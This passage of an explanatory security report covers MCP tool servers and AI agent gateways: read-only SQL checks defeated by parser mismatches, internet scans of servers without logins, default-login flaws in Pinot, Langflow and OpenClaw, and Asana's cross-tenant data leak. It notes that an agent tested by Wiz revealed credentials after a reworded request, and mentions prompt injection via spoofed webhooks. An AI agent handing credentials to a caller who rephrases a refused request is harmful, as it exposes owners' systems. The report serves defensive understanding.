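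OSV gives the flaw a severity of 9.2 out of 10. The damage depends on the database role, because PostgreSQL lets a role read the server's files only if an administrator has granted that privilege. If Postgres MCP Pro is connected as a superuser, the flaw could expose any file the database program can open. With an ordinary role, PostgreSQL itself would block the forbidden function.

According to the trade publication Forkast, a researcher reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and restricted mode was the setting recommended for production. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) still listed no fixed version on 3 December, though it also had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Glama's *20 Best PostgreSQL MCP Servers, Compared* (2026), updated in November, recommends the product to most readers ahead of every other server, but suggests a different one for a production database that the agent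 must not change. Forkast advises users to connect with a role that can't read server files, and to limit who can reach the tool server, until a fix is released.

### Two readings of the same text

In all of these products, the tool server interprets the query text to predict what it would do, and the database then interprets the same text again to run it. The database's interpretation determines what the query does, so the check is reliable only if the two always agree. If a checker handles 999 of the language's 1,000 features correctly, anyone who finds the last one can still bypass it.

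pgAdmin, a program for managing PostgreSQL databases, shows how hard it is to make a check parse queries the same way the database does. Its AI assistant ran queries inside a read-only transaction and had the same flaw as Anthropic's server. The developers first tried to fix this by using a parsing library to confirm that the text contained exactly one statement and that this statement did not end the transaction. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), the library and PostgreSQL had different rules for where quoted text ends, so the library could count one statement in text that PostgreSQL would run as several.

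The next proposed fix was to make PostgreSQL itself refuse multiple statements, as Datadog's patch had done. This fix had no effect in an ordinary installation, because the software connecting pgAdmin to the database silently ignored the instruction unless an administrator had filled in an optional setting. The developers finally enforced this restriction on the assistant's own connection and confirmed on a live database that PostgreSQL rejected the text. Version 9.17 includes this fix.

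pgAdmin's first fix tried to predict what PostgreSQL would do with the query text, while its last fix relied on PostgreSQL itself. Some developers of query checkers acknowledge that this prediction is difficult. Packagist's *afiqsazlan / laravel-mcp-safe-sql* describes a MySQL query checker that copies MySQL's rules for comments exactly, "because every divergence is a bypass". On the Python package index PyPI, the description of another checker, dbread, warns that if the database user has write access, a single gap in the parser can let a change through.

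Even with a perfect count of statements, a read-only transaction blocks only changes to the database's contents. It doesn't block functions that act on something else, such as those that disconnect other users or read files on the server. Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp*, which reproduces the documentation of a newer PostgreSQL tool server by Yaw Labs, notes that these functions run normally inside such a transaction if the role has the necessary privileges.

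Checkers are still worth having. A model's accidental delete command won't be deliberately disguised, so even a crude list will often catch it. A parser can also refuse a query before it reaches the database. Pauly's product uses the parser as its main defence and the read-only transaction as a backup. Yaw Labs relies mainly on the database role, but notes that creating a second role is awkward on some hosted databases, where an extra check in the tool server is useful.

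AWS recommends combining the denylist with a restricted role to defend against attackers. The role limits the damage from any query the denylist misses.

### What a restricted role stops, and what it doesn't

If a role may only read a table, PostgreSQL refuses any query that would change the table, however the query is worded. This works because PostgreSQL checks permissions after it has worked out what the query means. Ending a read-only transaction doesn't get around the check, since the role has no permission to write outside the transaction either.

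Redpanda's *SQL Managed MCP Server* describes a commercial tool server with a setting that turns off its write tool. The user still has to supply a database account with read-only privileges to keep every query read-only.

A role that can't write may still read far too much. Yaw Labs recommends what it calls a least-privileged role, but its example grants read access to the whole database. That role would prevent an agent from deleting customers' records, but in the Supabase demonstration it would have let the agent read the access tokens. The model's provider may also receive whatever the agent reads. Pauly gives the example of a users table with a column of secret keys, which a model could read and pass on even without an attack.

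Read-only queries can also exhaust a database. Anthropic's reference server set no time limit, so one query could occupy a connection for an hour, and no row limit, so one query could return a whole table. Yaw Labs' server stops a statement after 30 seconds by default and returns at most 1,000 rows. It also keeps at most five connections open, so without the time limit, five very slow queries could keep all others waiting.

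The subtlest remaining problem comes from sharing those connections. Opening a connection takes time, so many servers keep a pool of open ones and reuse them for different callers. PostgreSQL lets an ordinary role change certain settings for its own session, and the changes can last as long as the connection. Datadog Security Labs showed that one caller of the reference server, even without permission to write data, could set a time limit so short that other people's queries failed. By default, the pool closed a connection after ten idle seconds, but on a busy server a connection might not be idle that long. Datadog's patch discards the connection after every call, which slows each call slightly but gives the next caller a clean session.

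## Tool servers open to the internet: four scans from 2025 and 2026

An attacker trying to bypass a read-only mode must first send a query to the tool server, usually through an agent or a user's account. If the server is on the internet and requires no login, anyone can call it directly. Since mid-2025, security companies and academics have tried to count these servers. Their totals range from 492 to more than 21,000, largely because they looked in different places and counted different things.

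The problem affects only servers that accept connections over a network, because a stranger can't call one that exchanges messages only with programs on the user's own computer. MCP's designers first had such local servers in mind, and a login seemed unnecessary because the operating system already keeps outsiders away. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces today's missing logins to that origin. Developers have since moved many servers to cloud hosts, and several popular hosts give each program a public web address without requiring a login.

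### A stranger with the server's password

Suppose a company's customer database accepts connections only from the tool server, and only with a long password, which the tool server stores as a credential. If the tool server accepts calls from anyone, a stranger can use it to look up a customer's address without knowing the password. The server supplies the password when it queries the database, then returns the result.

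In *It's 2 AM*, Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, describes such a server as a proxy, a program that passes on requests for others. The database's precautions are still in place, but they only protect it from people who don't go through the tool server. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, except that nobody has to trick the server.

As in the Supabase demonstration, the owner may never notice, because the database logs only permitted requests from its usual account. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that there are no failed logins or bursts of refused requests to set off alarms. The tool server's own log might show an unfamiliar address, but only if somebody keeps that log and knows which callers to expect. Wiz therefore recommends prevention, either by adding a login or by narrowing the stored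 credential until it reaches nothing sensitive.

Strangers can also do harm without taking data. If the server stores a key to a paid service, they can use that service at the owner's expense. A million lookups at one cent each would cost the owner $10,000. The provider might also block the key because of the heavy traffic, which would cut off the owner's own agents.

### Why an open tool server is easier to misuse than other open interfaces

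Developers were leaving web interfaces open to the internet long before MCP. A stranger who finds an ordinary one may have to work out which commands it accepts and what they do. An MCP server provides this information on request, and the descriptions that help a model choose a tool are just as useful to an attacker.

Ordinary interfaces also differ from one another, so a program written to misuse one may not work on another. But any MCP client can communicate with any MCP server that uses a compatible version of the protocol, so neither developers nor attackers have to write a new connector for every service.

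Wiz concedes that the difference is one of degree. An ordinary interface can also publish a description of itself, and AI is making it easier to write programs that explore unfamiliar interfaces.

On some exposed servers, the tool is itself a language-model agent with access to the server's command line. Such a tool has no fixed list of actions, so only the model's judgement determines what a caller may do. One agent that Wiz tested refused a direct request for credentials, then revealed them when the researchers reworded the request.

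### What the four scans counted

In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet. Its team checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring a login (Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*). The team did not call any of the tools, so it did not learn whether a stranger could use them.

The team searched for servers that answered strangers, so a server that demanded a login at the first message would probably not have been among the 1,862. The result of 119 out of 119 therefore doesn't show that hardly any MCP server had a login. Goldberg's summary nevertheless calls all the discovered servers insecure, and Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* later reported that none of the 1,862 required authentication. Goldberg took the fairly low total as a sign that few organisations had adopted MCP yet. Many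 of the servers were unstable and had bugs.

Bitsight's scan, published in December 2025, found roughly 1,000 servers that required no authorization and retrieved each one's list of tools. The lists included tools for reading customer records, sending WhatsApp messages in bulk and running commands on the server. Cruz inferred from these lists what an attacker might be able to do, but did not test any of it.

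Bitsight's total was lower than Knostic's five months earlier, but the problem hadn't necessarily shrunk, because Bitsight tested only addresses that looked promising and removed false positives. It also found more than 1,100 apparent *honeypots* (decoys that security researchers set up to attract and record attackers), which outnumbered the servers in its count. An early count in TrendAI's *MCP Security* found 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encryption.

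Censys found far more, identifying 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 internet addresses by 28 April 2026, four days after it began collecting this data. Based on tool names, it classified 1,056 services (about 8 percent) as offering direct database queries and 687 (about 5 percent) as offering control of the system they ran on, such as running commands. Many of the database tools were advertised as able to run any SQL, which combines two anti-patterns, a generic query tool and a missing login.

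But Censys never called a tool either, and a tool's name doesn't prove what the tool does. Censys noted that a listed tool might be a dummy or might ask for a token when used. It also concluded that one group of servers, spread across 18 hosts, was most likely a decoy or an invented test, though the servers appeared to offer a company's production settings and many keys.

The Censys total also counts services rather than careless owners. One address hosted 177 services. About 43 percent of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other, and a group of 319 near-identical services were each named after an American telephone area code. By 6 May the total had passed 21,000. A jump that large in eight days probably reflects the scanner's growing coverage more than new servers.

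Wiz's 2026 study is the only one of the four in which researchers called tools. It found MCP in 80 percent of cloud environments, the machines and services that organisations rent from cloud companies. About one in six of the environments with MCP exposed at least one MCP server to the internet, or about 13 percent of all cloud environments.

Out of every 100 exposed servers:

- about 70 gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools
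- about 42 returned real data when the researchers called a tool
- about 10 exposed a sensitive system, such as a production database or an internal mailbox

If each group falls within the one before it, 28 of the 70 servers that listed their tools returned no real data, and another 32 returned real data but led to nothing sensitive. Some of the 28 blocked anonymous calls, which is a sound design. Only about one in seven of the 70 servers led to a sensitive system. The other three scans would have counted all 70 alike, because they stopped at the list of tools.

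Wiz says that anonymous access isn't automatically a risk and that many servers allow it by design. Cruz found several servers that let AI applications read a product's public documentation. A server like this needs no login as long as any credential it stores can't reach anything else.

Ten in 100 is still a serious rate for servers that anyone can call. Some belonged to Fortune 500 companies, and the exposed data included employees' personal details and, in a few cases, passwords and keys. The figure may understate the danger, because many servers listed tools that could change or delete records, and the researchers did not call these in case they worked.

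Wiz's 10 percent rate may not hold for the servers Censys counted, so multiplying the two to get about 1,250 sensitive systems open to strangers would be unreliable. Wiz studied organisations' cloud environments, while Censys also found hobby projects and at least one server that seemed to be somebody's laptop. Wiz also published rounded rates without the number of servers behind them, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

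### Newer counts

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., May 2026) reported a larger academic count. The team started with 28,715 possible servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server. Of the 7,973, 3,233 had no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a person log in and give a program a limited token without revealing their password to it.

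The team then checked a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer management system, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses. This fits Wiz's pattern, in which only a few of the open servers pose a serious risk.

Padilla scanned four times in July 2026 and confirmed a total of 640 servers. In the 21 July scan, 106 of 464 servers let callers use tools without a credential. The study's headline figure of 91.8 percent is the share of servers without OAuth, including some that required a fixed token or key. Padilla also tested only servers that had answered an anonymous first message, which excludes many servers with a proper login. For both reasons, the 91.8 percent can't be used to estimate how many MCP servers are open.

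Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many of these were probably temporary copies that developers had put online for a test. A short-lived server gives attackers little time, but its owner may put the same code online again at another address. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical, only 9 had disappeared.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found a much smaller share of open servers in two public directories of MCP servers. Of the 76 servers Sohail could reach, 63 required a login, 7 were open, and 6 failed to complete a connection. The sample is small, and Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025. Owners of listed servers may also be more careful, since they expect strangers to connect.

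The newest figure comes from Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, a cloud engineer's blog post updated on 2 December. It reports that 53 percent of 8,774 remote servers lacked authentication. The post deserves less weight than Zhou and colleagues' study, but its figure is closer to theirs than Padilla's or Sohail's are.

| Count | Servers counted | Share without a login | Main reason for caution |
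|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 41% | Many were tests or demonstrations |
| Padilla, 21 July run | 464 confirmed servers | 23% | Leaves out servers that refused the first message |
| Sohail | 76 reachable servers | 9% | Small sample from two directories |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 remote servers | 53% | One engineer's blog post |

The share of MCP servers that are open without a login depends on what counts as an MCP server. A count that includes abandoned experiments will find more open servers than one limited to products meant for use. In all of these counts, though, many servers don't require a login.

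Servers that require a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over a user's account. The team chose these servers because it could test their whole login process from outside, so the result may not hold for the other servers that used OAuth.

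### Are outsiders looking for these servers?

In late 2025, GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, set up three kinds of decoy MCP server. One had no login, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's server with a key left exposed on purpose. According to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), the company reported that "no MCP-specific payload or exploitation attempts appeared".

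By the following summer this had changed. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines 14 days of logs from one small web host with a few little-visited sites. The host had no MCP server, yet 49 internet addresses had sent it correctly formed opening messages for one. The logs also contained requests for files where AI coding assistants keep settings and credentials.

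Santander Pelaez, who works with the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that tracks internet threats, concluded that this was broad, opportunistic scanning. That seems right, but an opening message doesn't show why someone sent it. Censys had started its own scans that April, and academics were sending similar messages, so some of the 49 addresses may have belonged to researchers, although the requests for credential files are harder to explain innocently.

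Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a study that used decoys, provides better evidence of hostile intent. The first attack pattern it describes is the targeting of MCP servers. An owner therefore can't count on an open server staying unnoticed, even at a small organisation that nobody would deliberately choose to attack.

### How MCP's login rules changed

MCP's first version, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization framework and left authorization entirely to developers (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

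The next version came out on 26 March 2025. Its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) begins with "a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1", but the rules that Model Context Protocol published with this version made authorization optional from the start. The version also introduced labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

On 18 June 2025 the standard moved login from the tool server to a dedicated authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues tokens (Parecki, 2025). This spares the developer of a small tool server from writing a login system, which is easy to get wrong. The standard also began requiring clients to use resource indicators, which state the server a token is meant for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Without them, a malicious server might obtain a token that works somewhere else.

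The version of 25 November 2025 made it easier for clients to find the right authorization server. It also let a client request more permissions as a task required them, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). For example, an agent could start with permission to read a calendar and request permission to change it only when the user wanted to move a meeting.

The largest revision of MCP came on 28 July 2026. Developers were then downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several new requirements for clients. When an authorization server identifies itself in its reply, the client must check that this is the server it expected. A client must also never use credentials from one authorization server with another.

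The July version also began to phase out dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar program register itself automatically with an authorization server. Zhou and colleagues had found flaws in this feature on 96.6 percent of the OAuth servers they tested. The preferred replacement has a program describe itself in a document that the authorization server can look up. Under the standard's new policy, deprecated features stay available for at least twelve months, which gives developers time to switch.

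Another change affects how servers check their callers. The July version removed the opening exchange and the option to treat a series of calls as one session, so each request must now be self-contained. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that companies that inspected only the start of a session must now inspect every call. A server that needs to keep information between calls can give the client a short piece of text, called a handle, to send back later. Because the handle may appear in the conversation, the server must also check that the caller presenting it is allowed to use it.

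These revisions mostly improved the login for servers that have one, and none required every server to have one. The rules Cruz quoted in December 2025 still called authorization optional, so Sohail overstates the June 2025 version in writing that it made OAuth mandatory for all hosted servers. The July 2026 version also leaves authorization optional, so a developer can update an open server to that version and comply with the standard without adding a login.

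### Old software or a missing default?

Wiz blames much of the exposure on old software. It reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the original 2024 version, which had no login system. In Censys's data, however, only 8.3 percent of services used the 2024 version, and 89.4 percent used the March 2025 version.

A few months of updates couldn't plausibly account for such a gap. The two companies scanned different groups of servers, which may explain part of it. The version a scanner proposed could also have influenced the one it recorded, because before July 2026 a client and a server agreed on a version in their opening exchange. Neither company's report addresses the other's figure, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

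Censys also called the March 2025 version the latest stable one, but two newer versions had come out by the time of its scan. By its figures, most servers were therefore two versions behind.

Moving the servers to a newer version would help more if Wiz is right that many of them date from before the login rules, because it would at least give their owners a standard login to switch on. If Censys is right, most of the owners already had that option and hadn't used it, so a newer version alone would change little.

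Sohail's results suggest that the hosting company's default matters more. Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers, puts its own login in front of every server it hosts, which protects even developers who never think about adding one. Of the 56 Smithery servers that Sohail reached, 53 required a login and none was open. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required a login and 7 were open. Sohail cautions that careful developers may prefer Smithery, so the default may not explain the whole difference.

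Padilla wants MCP's software kits to work the same way, with OAuth on by default for any server that accepts connections over the web. Developers could turn it off with one setting, for example to offer public documentation. If they forgot about the login, strangers wouldn't be able to use the server.

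## Servers and gateways shipped without a working login

Several popular products did the opposite of what Padilla proposed. They shipped with the login switched off, or with one that let strangers through, so an owner could follow the setup instructions exactly and still end up with an open server.

The scans counted servers already online, while Akamai examined the software of about 300 MCP servers that it describes as official. Its researchers looked at how each server handled authentication and authorization, what its tools could do, and how it sent commands to the system behind it. They built an automated, AI-assisted program to replicate and analyse so many servers.

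The review found vulnerabilities in the servers for three widely used products. The Apache Doris server's validator did not check one parameter, and the Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS servers let strangers call tools without logging in.

Akamai published results for three of the 300 servers and gave no estimate of what its program might have missed, so the figures don't show that only 1 percent of the servers had the problem. The same gaps make it hard to judge Akamai's claim that the three are "representative samples of a broader problem".

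### Apache Pinot: three defaults that added up

Apache Pinot is a database for running fast queries on constantly changing data, such as visits to a website. The company StarTree wrote Pinot's tool server.

A program that accepts connections listens on one or more of the computer's network interfaces. Only programs on the same computer can connect through the *loopback* interface, also called localhost. A program that listens on every interface also accepts connections from other machines, possibly including any machine on the internet.

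OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026) traces the Pinot flaw to three defaults. When running as a web service, the server listened on every network interface. Its login was off, so it offered all its tools to anyone who connected.

A server with a login often has to listen on every interface, and a server that only its owner's computer can reach may not need a login. But listening on every interface without a login let any machine that could reach the server use its stored credential, which OSV says typically belonged to a privileged account. A firewall might still have kept outsiders from reaching the server.

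Callers could run queries on any table the credential could read. They could also use four of the tools to create or change table structures and settings. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.0, partly because a fault in one program gave access to a separate system. The score is based on a credential with write access. With a read-only Pinot account, strangers could still have read the data but not changed the tables.

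Akamai contacted StarTree on 30 September 2025, and two weeks later the server gained an OAuth login. But the login was optional and off by default, so a new installation was as open as before.

This probably explains why the sources disagree about which versions are vulnerable. Akamai lists version 1.1.0 and earlier, while OSV and NVD's *CVE-2026-49257 Detail* (2026) include everything up to 3.0.1. An owner who relied on Akamai's list might have thought version 3.0.1 was safe, but it was safe only with the login turned on.

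An independent researcher reported the unsafe defaults on 23 May 2026, and version 3.1.0 fixed them two days later, almost eight months after Akamai's first message. The new version listens only on the loopback interface by default, and it refuses connections from other machines unless OAuth is on. It also checks queries with a parser instead of looking at their first word.

### Alibaba: a missing login the maker left in place

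Alibaba RDS installs and runs databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL for customers. Akamai found that one component of the RDS tool server offered a tool to anyone who could reach it.

The tool takes a question and returns the stored descriptions of the database tables that best match it. A model can use it to find out which table holds invoices, for example. The tool doesn't return the invoices themselves, but the descriptions may include table names and structures. An intruder could use these to plan a theft, and a name such as "pending_layoffs" would be sensitive by itself.

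Akamai reported the flaw on 17 November 2025. Eight days later Alibaba decided not to fix it and classified the report as "not applicable". Akamai does not give Alibaba's reason. Customers may not know that the server lacks a login, and so may not keep it behind a firewall. Alibaba could argue that doing so is their responsibility, and that table descriptions are less sensitive than the data.

Akamai then took the matter to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and makers handle security flaws, and was waiting for a response when it published its findings. It lists every version of the server as affected.

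### Langflow: automatic login as an administrator

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows. It can offer those workflows to other agents as tools through MCP. IBM handles reports of Langflow's security flaws.

For much of 2026, Langflow skipped its login system by default. An automatic login made every visitor a superuser, with full administrator access, without asking for a password. This is convenient for a developer trying the program on a laptop. But the setting was on in every new installation until somebody turned it off, even though, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), the code contained a warning that it "should only be used in development environments".

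IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* reports that anyone who could reach Langflow over a network could get an administrator's token. An intruder could use the token for 365 days unless the owner found a way to cancel it.

The automatic login also made other flaws much more serious. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes a component that failed to restrict the Python code it ran. An attacker would normally need an account to use the component, but the automatic login gave everybody access.

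In a bulletin of 2 July, IBM (2026) described a similar flaw, in which the automatic login and a function that executes code together gave strangers full control of a default installation. That August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. At the end of October, the catalogue contained six Langflow flaws.

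IBM issued repairs throughout the summer and autumn, but each left another way in.

| IBM bulletin, 2026 | What a stranger could get | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Full control of a default installation | 1.10.1 |
| 14 July | Access to a built-in administrator account | 1.10.2 |
| 28 October | A way past the login and, through a separate flaw, the ability to run code | 1.13.0 |

The July problem with the built-in account affected even careful owners. IBM (2026) classed it as hard-coded credentials, meaning a username and password written into the program and so identical in every copy. The security company Horizon3.ai explains in *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* that Langflow was supposed to remove this account when an owner turned off automatic login, but the removal failed if anyone had already used automatic login. The owner would then see a login page,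 but strangers could still get in with the default password.

In August, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* reported weaknesses in how Langflow's Model Context Protocol features enforced authentication and decided which requests to trust. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists flaws including one that let callers bypass a restriction to localhost.

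IBM's bulletin of 28 October covered four flaws in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could be exploited without an account. IBM attributed CVE-2026-93680, which let strangers bypass security restrictions, to "improper authentication". It described another flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control".

The bulletin did not make clear whether turning off automatic login would have protected an owner. A public test for CVE-2026-93680 had run on a server with automatic login on, so it did not settle the question either. IBM offered no workaround, so upgrading was the only sure remedy.

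Langflow 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default. Owners who had relied on it had to set up password sign-in before upgrading or risk locking themselves out. Langflow's documentation warns owners who are locked out not to delete or reinstall the program, because they could permanently lose their workflows. Requiring a password from the start would have avoided this problem.

### OpenClaw: a gateway that trusted its own machine

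OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people use to automate parts of their lives and work. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the software engineer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 at Anthropic's request. It later became OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's gateway connects the assistant to its owner's chat apps and other services. The owner manages the gateway through a control page in a web browser. In early 2026, a researcher using a search engine for internet-connected machines found more than 900 of these gateways open to the internet. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* reports that many had no authentication and that they exposed keys for Anthropic's models, tokens for Telegram and Slack, and months of private chats.

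The number of exposed Clawdbot gateways without a login is uncertain. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong's ITS, describes all 900 or more as unauthenticated. Xcitium's more detailed account describes only "many" of them that way.

Xcitium blames the gateway's automatic approval of connections from localhost. Automatic approval was meant to save owners from logging in to a program on their own computer, but it failed when they put the gateway behind a *reverse proxy*, which receives visitors' requests and passes them to another program. People often use a reverse proxy to give a private program a public web address or an encrypted connection.

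When a stranger visits the proxy's public address, the proxy opens its own connection to the gateway. If both programs run on the same machine, that connection comes from localhost. The gateway checks where the connection came from and, because it is local, lets the stranger in as the owner.

Tenable, another security company, lists this bypass separately from a simpler mistake, in which users left the control page on the public internet without a password. Some of the 900 gateways may therefore have been open because of the proxy problem and others because of their owners' settings, but no published figures show how many there were of each.

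The same assumption appeared elsewhere in OpenClaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a flaw in a webhook, an address that a chat service called when a message arrived. The webhook checked for a password, except on requests from localhost. When OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, strangers could therefore send the assistant messages that appeared to come from the chat service. This also made prompt injection possible.

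OpenClaw has since changed much of this. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway now requires a login by default, and the setup process creates a token even if only programs on the same computer can connect. The gateway won't start if its owner makes it reachable from other machines without setting up a login. It also rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords printed in its documentation.

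The gateway also no longer treats every connection from localhost as local. Proxies usually add a header to each request with the visitor's original address. If a request has this header but comes from a proxy the owner hasn't listed as trusted, the gateway doesn't treat the request as local and rejects it if the login is off.

Some companies want the proxy to handle the login and tell the gateway who the user is. In that mode, OpenClaw rejects proxies on the same machine unless the owner explicitly allows them, because any program on the machine could pretend to be the proxy. OpenClaw's security check marks this mode as critical even when it is set up correctly, to remind the owner that the proxy controls access. According to the release notes *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, local callers that bypass the proxy must now present a token instead of being accepted automatically.

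A new browser or other device normally needs the owner's approval, but the gateway still automatically approves one that connects directly from the same machine. This is less risky than before because the device also needs the token.

### The assumption that whoever can reach the port is the owner

A port is the numbered address at which a program accepts connections. Pinot's server, Langflow and OpenClaw's gateway allowed callers to use them without logging in if the callers could reach the port or their connection appeared to be local.

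Running a server without a login often works on a laptop at home. If the server listens only on the loopback interface, other machines can't connect to it. Even if it listens on every interface, a home router usually blocks connections from the internet, so only other devices on the home network can reach it. A password prompt may then seem like a pointless interruption.

The arrangement can fail when the owner moves the program to a rented server, perhaps to keep the assistant running while the laptop is closed. Rented servers often have a public internet address, so a setting that let a tablet in the next room connect may now let anyone on the internet connect. The program and its settings haven't changed and it works just as before, so the owner may have no reason to suspect a problem.

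A firewall can make up for some unsafe defaults, but owners may misjudge what it covers. Many people run server software in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs. According to OpenClaw's documentation, Docker, a popular container system, routes connections to published ports differently from ordinary incoming traffic. An owner may therefore block a port in the usual firewall rules and still leave the container reachable. The documentation includes separate firewall rules for this case.

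Even a program that accepts connections only from its own laptop isn't completely private, because the owner's browser runs code on that laptop from every website the owner visits. IBM warned that Langflow's permissive settings for requests from other websites could let a malicious site steal an administrator's token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's control page that could send the gateway's token to an attacker if the owner clicked a malicious link. The attacker could then take control of the gateway even if it listened only on the loopback interface, because the owner's browser made the connection.

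A localhost address shows which machine opened the last connection, but not who made the request or whether the owner wanted it. Trusting every localhost connection is like admitting anyone who comes through a building's staff entrance, including visitors an employee let in by mistake.

### Why a gateway multiplies the loss

A gateway may hold credentials for many systems, so one missing login check can expose all of them, while a tool server with one stored credential can expose only one system.

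A company with 30 employees might run all their assistants through one gateway. If each employee connects six accounts, including email, a calendar and a code-hosting site, the gateway holds credentials for 180 accounts. A stranger who gets into the gateway can use all of them, even if every account has a strong password and careful login rules.

The intruder may also be able to send messages or run tools in the owner's name, because a gateway carries out requests. Afterwards, the company would have to replace 180 credentials, and it couldn't undo the exposure of the private messages.

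A working login doesn't necessarily limit access within a gateway. OpenClaw warns that a shared token or password for its web interface gives full operator access, even to a caller who asks for narrower permissions. In the imaginary company, any employee with the shared token could control the whole gateway. OpenClaw therefore advises owners not to share these credentials with people they don't trust, and to run separate gateways for groups that shouldn't have access to one another's data.

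Gateways are still useful because a company with 40 tool servers can put one login in front of them all and keep one record of their use, which is easier than relying on 40 developers to do it separately. Smithery's login does this for the servers it hosts. But the owner should protect the gateway as carefully as the most sensitive system behind it, and connect only the systems the assistant needs.

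### Refusing to start, and checking every call

Pinot's server and OpenClaw's gateway now refuse an owner's attempt to make them reachable from other machines without a login. The owner sees the problem during setup, before any stranger can use the server. A warning in the documentation is weaker because people can miss it, as probably happened with Langflow's warning about automatic login.

Requiring a login means a few minutes of setup and some annoyance for developers who only want to test something. OpenClaw reduces this by creating the token for them.

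This safeguard has a gap because a program can check which interface it listens on but may not be able to tell who can reach it through another program. Pinot's repaired server allows connections from its own machine without a login. If an owner puts a public reverse proxy on that machine, outside requests will reach the server as local connections, and its startup check will still pass. OpenClaw looks for a proxy's notes, which helps only if the proxy adds them. Requiring a token from local callers as well is safer because it doesn't depend on where the connection came from.

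The program also has to check that token on every call and at every address where it accepts requests. Two flaws in OpenClaw, since fixed, show how easily developers can miss a check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes a flaw that let callers skip the device check by supplying a token, before the gateway had confirmed that the token was valid. OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) describes an address that supplied settings to the control page and answered callers without a token even though the login was on, until version 2026.4.22 fixed it.

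Langflow's MCP address also required no login. According to The Hacker News, the public test for CVE-2026-93680 could list the server's tools there without credentials. When each address needs its own login check, the developers of a program with 50 addresses have 50 chances to forget one. It is safer to put a single check in front of all 50 and make developers exempt any public address by name, because a new address they forget about will then require a login.

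## Responses that return too much: Asana and tools that hand back secrets

A login keeps strangers away from a tool server, but it doesn't limit what the server sends to the callers it accepts. A *leaky response* answers a permitted call with data that the caller shouldn't have or that the task doesn't need. There are four common forms:

- data belonging to another customer of the same service
- a whole record when the task needs only a few fields
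- passwords, keys or tokens from a log or a settings file
- internal detail in an error message, such as the address of a database

Returning a whole record is less obviously a fault than showing one customer's data to another, because the tool works and the developer didn't have to choose fields. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of tools for Salesforce, a customer database, that can fetch any record when the agent needs only records about possible sales.

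### Five weeks at Asana

Asana sells software that companies use to plan projects and assign tasks. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server so that customers could ask assistants such as ChatGPT about their work. On 4 June it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the bug appears to have been in the server since its release about five weeks earlier.

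The data at risk included projects, teams and tasks. A user's own permissions still limited which kinds of data the server could return, but the data could come from another organisation. TechRadar adds that the data may also have included discussions and uploaded files.

Asana said that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers. That figure probably includes every organisation where someone had used the MCP server, because Asana notified all of them. If so, it counts the customers at risk, and the number whose data reached someone outside the organisation could be much smaller. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, and Asana stressed that nobody had hacked its systems.

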